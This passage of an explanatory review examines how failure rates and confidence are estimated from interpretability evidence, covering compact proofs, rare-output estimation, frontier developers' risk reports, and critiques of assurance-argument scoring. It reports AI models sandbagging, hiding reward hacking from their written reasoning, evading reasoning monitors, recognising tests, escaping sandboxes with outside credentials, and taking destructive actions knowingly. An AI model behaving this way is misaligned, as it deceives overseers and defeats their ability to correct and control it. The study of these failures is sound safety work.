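They call the result the probability of misclassification per random input, and they tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. Some of them had earlier proposed a Bayesian way to combine prior knowledge with operating data, but did not discuss where that knowledge would come from. The newer method supplies it from measurements of robustness rather than from explanations.

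A heat map would be harder to use. Even if the engineer is right that her network relies on the sign, she has ruled out only one way for it to fail. Glare or a branch in front of the sign could still cause misses. To derive a failure rate from the network's mechanisms, she would need a complete list of the ways the network could exceed ε and a reason to dismiss each one.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a cautious rule for combining such judgements, where the doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about its parts. If the engineer lists ten ways to fail and is 99% sure that each is absent, her total doubt is at most 10%, so θ is at least 0.9. If she is only 91% sure about one, the upper limit on her doubt rises to 18% and the lower limit on θ falls to 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the rule for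 general use, because it gives very low confidence in long arguments and takes little account of how they are built. Even where the rule is suitable, the list of failures has to be complete, and an explanation of a single mechanism cannot show that it is.

### Proving a bound from the mechanism

If we fully understood how a network works, we might be able to calculate its accuracy without testing it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 very small transformers (the type of network used in most language models). Each one learned to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

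There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can check them all. Doing so proves a network's accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but it treats the network as a black box and would be impractical for anything larger. Gross and colleagues wanted shorter proofs that used an understanding of the network.

They found that the network gives each input number a weight and then copies the number with the most weight. Adding 1 to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest usually dominates. Inputs like 50, 49, 49, 49 are difficult because the three 49s together have almost as much weight as the 50.

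Gross and colleagues used this structure to show that the network must get an input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right. Each simpler input contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original. They therefore had to check far fewer inputs, only those with up to three different numbers. Even shorter proofs used more of the mechanism, for instance by replacing the full table of attention weights with a simple rule that larger numbers get more attention.

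| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Guaranteed limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Check up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 29.8% |

The middle proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3% and takes about four million times fewer operations than checking everything. This guarantee is much weaker for a safety argument than its apparent closeness to the true accuracy suggests, because it allows a failure rate of up to 4.7%, nearly 60 times the actual rate.

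### Why faithfulness affects the bound

The bounds are loose because a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. For example, one part of the network makes its attention depend on the order of the numbers. Setting this part to zero barely changed the accuracy, so a researcher running an ordinary experiment would conclude that it is irrelevant. A proof still has to allow for the most harmful effect it could have.

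A more faithful explanation allows a tighter guarantee. Some of the shorter proofs kept only the strongest pattern in the table of attention weights, which was on average about 620 times as strong as the next. When Gross and colleagues compared networks using proofs of the same length, the guarantees were tighter where this pattern was more dominant. In the clearest case, its dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. The tightness of a guarantee can therefore serve as a measure of faithfulness that doesn't depend on anyone finding the explanation convincing.

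Small errors can also add up. The table of attention weights is the product of several smaller tables, and simplifying the product directly caused only a small error. When the researchers instead simplified each smaller table separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

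However, a wrong explanation can't make the proof false. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) make this an explicit requirement in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their program, which takes a network and a proposed explanation, must return a valid lower bound on accuracy even if the explanation is nonsense.

Wu and colleagues applied this method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had published two conflicting explanations of how such networks work, and neither gave a useful bound. Using their own explanation, Wu and colleagues proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, three times as fast as by checking every input. The saving is small, but the result gave them an objective reason to prefer their explanation over the earlier two. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024)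 similarly backs an explanation with a formal proof, for networks that add numbers and keep the remainder.

### Proofs for larger models

People wrote all these proofs by hand for a specific task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity of several layers with one shared set of features. Most of the experiments use a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The bounds say something useful about a single processing layer, but nothing about the whole model, because of how errors pass from layer to layer:

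```
error after layer l  ≤  K × (error after layer l−1) + (new error in layer l)
```

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 3 in every layer, for example, an error in the first layer could be 81 times as large four layers later. The error would probably be smaller than that, but the proof has to cover the worst case.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, work with larger models but prove something more limited. Researchers often interpret a language model through a simpler stand-in network with features that people can name. Ladner and Althoff calculate how far the stand-in's output can differ from what it is supposed to reproduce, for any input in a region around a sentence, including versions of the sentence with synonyms. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the gap was larger in later layers. Retraining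 one stand-in cut the guaranteed limit on this gap by about 90%, but only two or three of its twenty strongest features were certain to stay among the strongest when the wording changed.

Their experiments with paraphrases, which didn't require proofs, went up to a model with 2 billion parameters. They verify each layer separately because current methods can't handle a whole language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guarantees about which parts of the input a model attends to, for models as deep as pretrained transformers. None of these guarantees for larger models bounds a failure rate.

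### Estimating rare outputs

An estimate can be useful without being a proof if it is usually close. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the problem of estimating how often a model produces an output too rare to observe by sampling. They tested methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using inputs such as random strings of hexadecimal characters. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times to estimate how often a given word or symbol would be its top prediction, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs.

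With ordinary sampling, 65,536 runs would nearly always produce no examples and an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton tried two kinds of alternative. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the output more common, then corrects for this:

```
P(output) = average of [ p(x) / q(x) ] × (1 if the output occurs, otherwise 0)
```

Here p(x) is the input's original probability and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution. An input that the new distribution makes 1,000 times more likely counts for a thousandth as much.

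The alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't require finding any input that produces the output. The best-known version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's internal activity just before the output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part of every record with the second part of every other record. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the output. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. If high values of one part never occur with high values of the other, the method counts combinations that the model could never produce.

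Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally more accurate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the same small models again and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate it.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁹ is the product of nine steps, each with a probability of 1/10. At each step, the method keeps the patterns of internal activity that come closest to producing the output and explores similar ones. It was less biased than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but its errors varied more from one output to another. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition,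 the older method, scored better because it tended to overestimate. A safety engineer would usually prefer overestimates too. Parulekar and Liu also caution that some of the internal patterns their method finds may not correspond to any possible text, and that its estimates are not guaranteed bounds.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate a network's average output without running it on examples. The method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the network's activity. In networks with four hidden layers, it estimated probabilities of around 2 in a million to within 30%, using about as much computation as 5,700 samples. Sampling would have needed hundreds of thousands of runs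 to see one such event.

But these networks were untrained, with random weights. Training gives the weights a structure that the method doesn't account for, and how to include it is an open problem. The method's advantage over sampling also shrinks as networks get deeper. For simple averages, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling in networks with two hidden layers, but only 10 to 100 times as efficient in networks with four.

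### Rare answers from full-sized models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study much larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) and Phi-4 (14 billion). They estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer if someone asked it the same question repeatedly. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

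Angell and colleagues use knowledge of the model's internals to estimate these probabilities with fewer attempts. They find a direction in its internal activity that separates refusing from complying, and push the activity along it to create a less safe version of the model. They then sample answers from this version and reweight them using importance sampling. If a harmful answer has a probability of 0.2 in the altered model and 0.0001 in the original, it counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a harmful answer. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

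Each estimate applies to one exact wording, and even a harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. A claim about a deployed model would also need a description of what people will ask it. Angell and colleagues therefore use the estimates for one set of questions to predict the average and worst-case risk on questions they haven't tested.

### What happens if the explanation is wrong

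| Method | What it needs from knowledge of the model | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Bayesian inference | A justified probability that the failure rate is zero or very low | The stated rate may be too low, and passing tests may not reveal it |
| Compact proof | A simpler description of the mechanism | The bound stays true but may become useless |
| Importance sampling with an altered model | A way to make the failure more common | The estimate is right on average, but may need far more samples |
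| Activation extrapolation | A description of how internal activity varies | The estimate may be too high or too low |

Compact proofs are the safest of these because they don't require trusting the explanation, but they have worked only on tiny models. Conservative Bayesian inference works for a system of any size, but it relies completely on the prior. If the engineers' prior of 90% should have been 50%, the worst-case failure rate after 1,000 passes is seven times what they reported, and they can't detect the error from the passes.

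Importance sampling is a good compromise, but an estimate that is right on average can still be misleading. If the altered model produces almost only one kind of harmful answer and the original model also produces another, most samples will miss the second kind and the estimate will usually be too low. Very occasionally, a sample will include an answer of the second kind with an enormous weight. This corrects the average over many runs but doesn't help someone who runs the method once.

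Compact proofs and estimates of rare outputs also need a description of the inputs. In these experiments the researchers chose that description themselves, specifying all sets of four numbers, random strings or a fixed question. Nobody has an equally exact description of the images a car's camera will capture on the motorway, so even a perfect proof about the sign classifier would depend on the assumption that the specified images represent the road.

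The engineer can still borrow the idea behind importance sampling. Suppose her heat maps hint that the network relies on orange cones, and road records show that 1% of construction sites have none. A random sample of 1,000 sites would include only about ten without cones. She could instead test 500 sites of each kind and weight the results by how common they are. If the network misses 1% of signs at sites with cones and 20% at the others (invented results), the overall rate is:

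```
0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.0119
```

If the hint was wrong and cones make no difference, her estimate is still unbiased, but it is less precise than it could have been because she used 500 tests on an unusual kind of site.

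## How do developers and reviewers of frontier models weigh interpretability evidence?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release, and some also publish risk reports, which assess how much danger the company's models pose. Both draw on findings from model internals and written reasoning. Their conclusions are usually expressed in words such as "low", without a probability, so readers face the same problem as someone given the engineer's "very likely, with high confidence".

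### Which claims the findings support

In June 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a language model that sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive as it took them. Behaviour alone can't show this, because a model that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions. The finding is evidence against the claim that such actions are honest mistakes.

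The same card rated alignment risk, the risk of catastrophic harm from a model with the wrong aims, as "very low". To work out how much the finding should have affected that rating, we would need to know how often the same analysis indicates such awareness in a model that really has misread its instructions. The auditing experiments on planted behaviours don't provide that rate.

Developers also use a model's written reasoning as evidence that it isn't "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming, when they test it for dangerous capabilities. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts for sandbagging and refusals, according to *Claude Opus 4.6* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. He describes Anthropic as arguing that a model might not mention sandbagging every time, but would be unlikely to sandbag and never mention it.

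If such a search of 1,000 independent transcripts found nothing, we could be 95% confident that the model mentions sandbagging in at most 0.3% of transcripts. But if it mentions sandbagging in only one in ten of the transcripts where it sandbags (an invented share), it could still be sandbagging in 3% of transcripts.

Anthropic also tested whether the reasoning contained a hidden code. It trained the model on paraphrased reasoning and found no loss of performance, which suggests that performance did not depend on information hidden in the exact wording. Mowshowitz objects that the test used mathematics problems, where there is nothing to hide.

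Google's practice is similar in some ways. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz lists the safeguards Google applies while its newest model is running. They include "introspection probes", which presumably read the model's internal activity, and monitors that read its written reasoning. Google counts these monitors among its most effective techniques.

Google frames its conclusion differently from Anthropic, saying it "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching a level of stealth and situational awareness at which it could undermine or evade human oversight. This is a cautious way to trigger extra safeguards, but the statement would be equally true whether the probability were 2% or 60%.

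### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has changed the wording of its grades only slightly, but the changes are informative. In the first report in the series, it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that report in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

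The summary of the Mythos 5 card at first gave the alignment risk as "low". On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the document. The company deliberately raised the grade to "low" in August, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A reader could have caught the original error only by comparing the summary with the body, because there was no calculation to check.

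In the card for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the August change to increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. In subjective logic, this would shift weight from belief to uncertainty and leave disbelief unchanged. A one-word grade can't show whether a developer now thinks harm is more likely or knows less than it thought.

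In November 2026, Anthropic kept the grade at "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, but he calls such assessments "a function of vibes", meaning that the company collects a lot of data and then makes an overall judgement. He adds that most of the resulting decisions have been good.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

The August report comes closest to a calculation. It describes the situation on 15 July 2026, when Anthropic's most capable models were Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. It considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research, hiding flaws in code for later models to exploit, or copying itself to outside computers.

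Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds and breaks down the risk from each, in effect, like this:

```
risk = likelihood of misalignment × harm × chance that nobody stops it
```

It grades most of the factors in words:

| Misalignment | Likelihood | Harm | Chance that nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known from observed cases | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, across most inputs | Very low | Not graded | Somewhat low |
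| Unknown, severe, only in certain contexts | Low (graded together with harm) | – | Low |

The formula shows where the argument is weakest. In the second row, for example, Anthropic isn't confident that it would stop the harm, so it relies mostly on the misalignment being very unlikely. But the formula multiplies probabilities, and Anthropic gives them in words. On the US intelligence scale, "very unlikely" means 5–20%, and few people would accept a 20% chance that a company's models are severely misaligned. Anthropic presumably means a much smaller probability, but readers have to guess how small.

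Several of the grades also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If that claim is true, severe misalignment would probably have left traces, so finding none is reassuring.

How reassuring it is depends on the detection rate, as with the engineer's search for shortcuts. Findings from model internals could raise that rate, because they don't depend on signs in the model's behaviour or writing.

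Anthropic acknowledged some gaps in the search. Sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, and at publication the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute.

### What METR accepted

METR had reviewed earlier reports in the series and seen material that Anthropic withheld from the public. For its review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also used its own estimates of the model's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that a model can complete. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

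In October 2026, METR published its review of the misalignment section of the August report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz concludes that METR doubted the methodology but agreed about the risk.

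METR agreed mainly because of what the models could not yet do, whereas findings about a model's internals mostly bear on its goals. Interpretability evidence can therefore have played only a secondary part in METR's agreement. Anthropic also relies on the models' limited capabilities in its argument about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. A model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic judged that its models weren't capable enough.

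Written reasoning may still have mattered indirectly. Tests can only show that a model's capability is limited if the model did its best, and Anthropic's search for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) relies partly on what models write. If their written reasoning is unreliable, some of the evidence about capability is less reliable too.

METR's main reason will also weaken as models become more capable, and eventually it will no longer hold. Evidence about the model's aims or the company's safeguards will then have to support a grade of "low". METR judged that evidence inadequate for Mythos 5 and Model 2. A developer that wanted to use interpretability to strengthen it would need to show how often its methods find severe misalignment when it is present, because METR was not confident about that rate.

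### A training run that hid the evidence

The share of bad behaviour that shows up in a model's written reasoning can change during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a clear example, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. The model could earn a reward by "reward hacking", taking a shortcut that satisfies the grader without doing the task properly. Google penalised shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's reasoning as well. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them in its reasoning.

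During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

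Imagine a developer who counts shortcuts by reading the reasoning. If we start with 1,000 shortcuts and treat the 26% rise as a rise in their number, the figures work out like this:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The developer would see a 10% improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. If she searched for hacking-related words instead of reading the transcripts, she would see a 61% improvement.

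The figures also give a likelihood ratio for clean reasoning, meaning reasoning that mentions no shortcut. If the model never mentions a shortcut it hasn't taken, the ratio is 0.112 at the start of training and 0.364 at the end. If 20% of solutions involve a shortcut, clean reasoning lowers the probability that a particular solution does to 2.7% at the start, but only to 8.3% at the end. An engineer who measured the ratio early in training and used it for the finished model would underestimate this probability by a factor of about three.

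Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present this run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google also avoids training against its monitors. This policy is sensible, but Mowshowitz thinks indirect pressure may still make the reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic has the same problem. In his commentary on Anthropic's August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses written reasoning that Anthropic exposed to grading pressure, in his words, "quite a lot".

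Even without such pressure, a model may be able to control what it writes. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this to a very high degree, and that nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet. Anyone who had treated that model's reasoning as strong evidence would have had to revise their judgement later, even though the model hadn't changed.

According to Mowshowitz, Gemini 4 Argon can often evade monitors of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. This suggests that written reasoning is better evidence on hard tasks, where the model needs to write out its steps, than on easy ones. A safety argument could therefore rely on written reasoning only for harms that would take a lot of planning. It would need separate detection rates for easy and hard tasks, because an average would hide the difference.

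### Models that recognise a test

The engineer's test result depends on the assumption that her test images represent the road. That assumption can fail only if she chooses unrepresentative images, because her classifier can't distinguish test images from others. A language model, however, may recognise a test, which developers call "evaluation awareness", and behave differently because of it.

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for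 Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

Suppose, as an invented worst case, that the model recognises 80% of the scenarios as tests and never escapes in those. All the escapes would then come from the other 20%, where the rate would be 3.1%/0.2, or 15.5%. That is still better than 39%, so the model has probably improved, but the rate in real use could be five times the published one.

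Correcting for a model's awareness of being tested requires measuring it, and what the model writes gives only a lower limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, describes tests of the model's internals as well as its writing. According to harshitrathod (2026), the model considered that it might be in a test, without writing this down, in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts. Anthropic judged that rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to keep its confidence in the behavioural tests.

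This is probably the most useful role for model internals in current practice, because neither behaviour nor writing can reveal awareness that a model keeps to itself. The 29% is a count, but it counts what the detector flagged. If we know the detector's hit and false-alarm rates, we can estimate the true share:

```
true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)
```

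With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the true share would be 27%. With rates of 50% and 5%, it would be 53%. These rates are invented, but they show that the same 29% could mean the model recognised about a quarter of the tests or more than half.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 risk report, also calls its ways of measuring awareness imperfect and accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. She adds that OpenAI reported similar behaviour in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's models became focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to obtain information about it.

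Written reasoning can also show that a good result has a worrying cause. In one test, Gemini 4 Argon considered tampering with a compiler, the program that turns source code into software, but rejected the idea. Mowshowitz quotes its reason: "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." A tester who scored only behaviour would record a success, but the stated reason gives little assurance that the model would reject tampering if it expected nobody to find out.

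Developers can check whether behaviour stays the same after release. Anthropic (2025) included "post-deployment continuity" in its pilot report's discussion of whether deception could distort its picture of the model. Such checks help with common behaviour, but a rare and harmful action may not appear until it has done damage.

### Making understanding part of the decision

METR could examine Anthropic's argument because its staff had the time and expertise to understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that the people who approve a model may lack that time or expertise. Companies work under time pressure, and AI tools can now produce documents that look coherent although nobody involved understands them. A safety case may therefore no longer be good evidence that the people who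 wrote it understood the system.

Barrett had earlier proposed using panels of language models to put probabilities on doubts. The August 2026 proposal takes a different approach and asks people to demonstrate what they understand. It covers four things: the system in its setting, the argument that it is safe, the decision, and the way somebody framed that decision. The team first writes an "Understanding Basis", which has to pass four checks:

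- The argument is logically sound and supports its main claim.
- It is "tethered" to evidence and facts.
- Its simplifications are true enough for the decision. The proposal calls these "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.
- It agrees with outside sources, or explains why it doesn't.

The third check suits interpretability well. A circuit diagram that leaves out weak connections is strictly false, so the team would have to argue that the missing connections don't matter for this decision. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues show why this is hard, because the parts that an explanation left out made their guarantees loose.

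The decision-maker then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement", a small safety case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. For each of the four things, they have to show that they can explain it, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise their view. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. They can treat even a feeling of unease as a prompt to look for new defeaters.

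Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. In the first, a fictional company called RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people, but the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. The team started from a safety case published by Google DeepMind and withdrew an inherited justification for human oversight. They also asked what would happen if the company took too long to respond to a warning, if the agent became more capable while the argument was still in force, or if bad code was already in robots the company had shipped. They might not have asked these questions if they had instead assigned a confidence score to the original argument.

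The second case was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superhuman AI. This case involves much greater uncertainty, and there is no system to measure. The researchers concluded that such an argument still needs tethering, but more to theoretical and structural arguments than to direct measurements.

The work's main limit is that the researchers designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but didn't give them to anyone. Both trials were also exercises by the team that proposed the method, so they show that the method can generate good questions, but not that it helps managers make better decisions. The method also includes no failure rate or probability that would define how much understanding is enough.

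More immediately, RobotCorp would need a safety case for the underlying model in order to judge the coding agent, but Barrett and colleagues note that frontier developers don't currently provide these to their customers.

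## Do the resulting numbers deserve trust, and what can be used in their place?

An engineer who converts her heat maps into an opinion and combines it with her test results may get a figure such as 0.935. The figure can be wrong even if every step looks sensible. It deserves trust only if claims with high scores turn out to be true more often than claims with low scores.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway looked for evidence of this in twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions, subjective logic or a related calculus, and one used weighted averages. The twelve included the methods of Denney and colleagues, Duan and colleagues, and Hobbs and Lloyd.

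Graydon and Holloway repeated each published example where they could, then altered it to see whether the result stayed plausible. They kept the original weights and rules so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the technique. They found a case with an implausible result for nine of the twelve papers. Two of the other three papers contained no example they could repeat, and Graydon and Holloway did not understand the third paper's example well enough to vary it fairly.

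### A failed test and a missing proof

Duan and colleagues used cumulative fusion, the operator that adds up evidence about one claim. Their example was an airport X-ray scanner, and one claim was that its software works as intended. Graydon and Holloway supposed that a proof supports this claim with the opinion (0.95, 0, 0.05), but that a test of the software fails, which gives (0, 0.95, 0.05). Fusion produces a tie:

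```
belief = disbelief = (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05²) = 0.49
```

They then added a source-code inspection that found no problems, giving it the weak opinion (0.6, 0, 0.4). Belief rises to 0.51 and disbelief falls to 0.47, so the software now looks more likely to work than not. But a wrong compiler setting could have caused the failed test, and neither the proof nor the inspection would reveal that. Somebody needs to find out why the test failed, and a team could use the calculation as an excuse not to.

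Belief in the scanner's top claim, that all causes of excess radiation have been eliminated, is 0.91. This is high because the original example combines the software and a safety timer with an "or" rule, which is right if the timer alone can prevent an overdose. If the argument needs both, belief would be about 0.4.

Another counterexample concerns a technique by Ayoub and colleagues, which averages the support for each hazard. Suppose a system has 21 hazards. Formal proofs support the claims about 20 of them with a score of 0.80 each, and the last has a score of 0.815. The average is 0.801. Now suppose that somebody entered the wrong premises for one proof, so its score drops to 0.05:

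```
(19 × 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765
```

The technique still accepts the system, even though there is almost no evidence that one hazard is under control, because 0.765 is far above the remaining uncertainty of about 0.10.

Graydon and Holloway also merged 19 of the sound hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that the score falls to 0.079 and that the technique now rejects the system, but they mistakenly divided the sum of the three scores by 21. Dividing by 3 gives 0.555, with an uncertainty of 0.075, so the system would still pass. Their objection still holds in a weaker form, because merging the hazards alone lowers the score from 0.765 to 0.555.

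Multiplying instead of averaging creates the opposite problem. In a technique by Cyra and Górski, an assessor can be certain that 4 of 20 hazards are under control, have "very high" confidence about 13 and "high" confidence about the other 3, and end up with "very low" confidence in the system.

### What the proposers offered as evidence

Most of the papers supported their technique with a single example that gave a reasonable answer. Graydon and Holloway found only two that offered more evidence than that.

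Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge short arguments. The technique's answers differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 steps on the rating scale, about as much as the students' own answers changed when they judged the same argument twice. However, Cyra and Górski had used the same data to set the technique's formulas, and agreement with students doesn't show that the answers are correct. Nair and colleagues gave a presentation to 21 safety experts, 13 of whom then agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate. The experts had no data on its accuracy, so the survey measured how convincing they found the presentation.

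Graydon and Holloway do not dispute the underlying probability theory. They conclude that those who propose these techniques bear the burden of proof, and that without strong, direct evidence, nobody should rely on the techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy. They also reject the argument that a doubtful number is better than none, because readers may trust it more than an equally doubtful verbal judgement.

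### Replies to the critique

Bloomfield and Rushby answered the critique in December 2025, alongside a new method for calculating confidence. Their main defence is that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged every claim in the argument true and resolved every defeater. A hazard with a score of 0.05 would stop the review before anyone averaged the scores. This is a good procedure, but it relies on the reviewers to catch the problem, because the formula still does not detect it.

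Bloomfield and Rushby do improve one formula. Zhao and colleagues built a Bayesian network in which a system's safety depended partly on whether the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1% in this network, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby instead multiply 90.0% by the confidence in the list, so the same change lowers confidence in safety from 89.9% to 0.09%.

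Their reply about splitting hazards is weaker. They call the example contrived and say that confidence in each smaller part would be lower than in the whole. That is true when the confidence comes from a test campaign, because each part has less data. But someone who is 95% sure that a whole group of hazards is under control must be at least 95% sure about each member. Their formula provides a better answer. It weights each hazard by its share of the risk, so the average need not change if the parts of a divided hazard share its original weight.

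The new method also has a counterexample of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and that static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the doubts multiply to 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply by their 90% confidence that the methods really are diverse and get 89.5%. Adding favourable evidence has therefore lowered confidence from 95% to 89.5%. In the worst case the methods overlap completely, and their own rule for that case gives 95%. Weighting the two cases gives a more sensible result:

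```
0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.99
```

This reply, like the original proposals, relies on worked examples and doesn't compare confidence scores with later failures. Hafver and colleagues mention other attempts to answer the critique, but say nobody has yet tested their own 2025 method on real cases.

### Thirteen hours or twenty-six

Diemert and Weber estimate what three of these methods would cost to apply. They model an argument of about 350 nodes, which is close to the average of six published arguments, and count the decisions that a user has to make. They assume that tools supply default settings for four out of five reasoning steps. Their assumptions imply the following times:

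| Method | Decisions | Judging the evidence | Setting up the reasoning steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certus (verbal scale) | 390 | 11 hours | 2 hours | 13 hours |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 11 hours | 3 hours | 14 hours |
| Belief functions | 735 | 22 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours |

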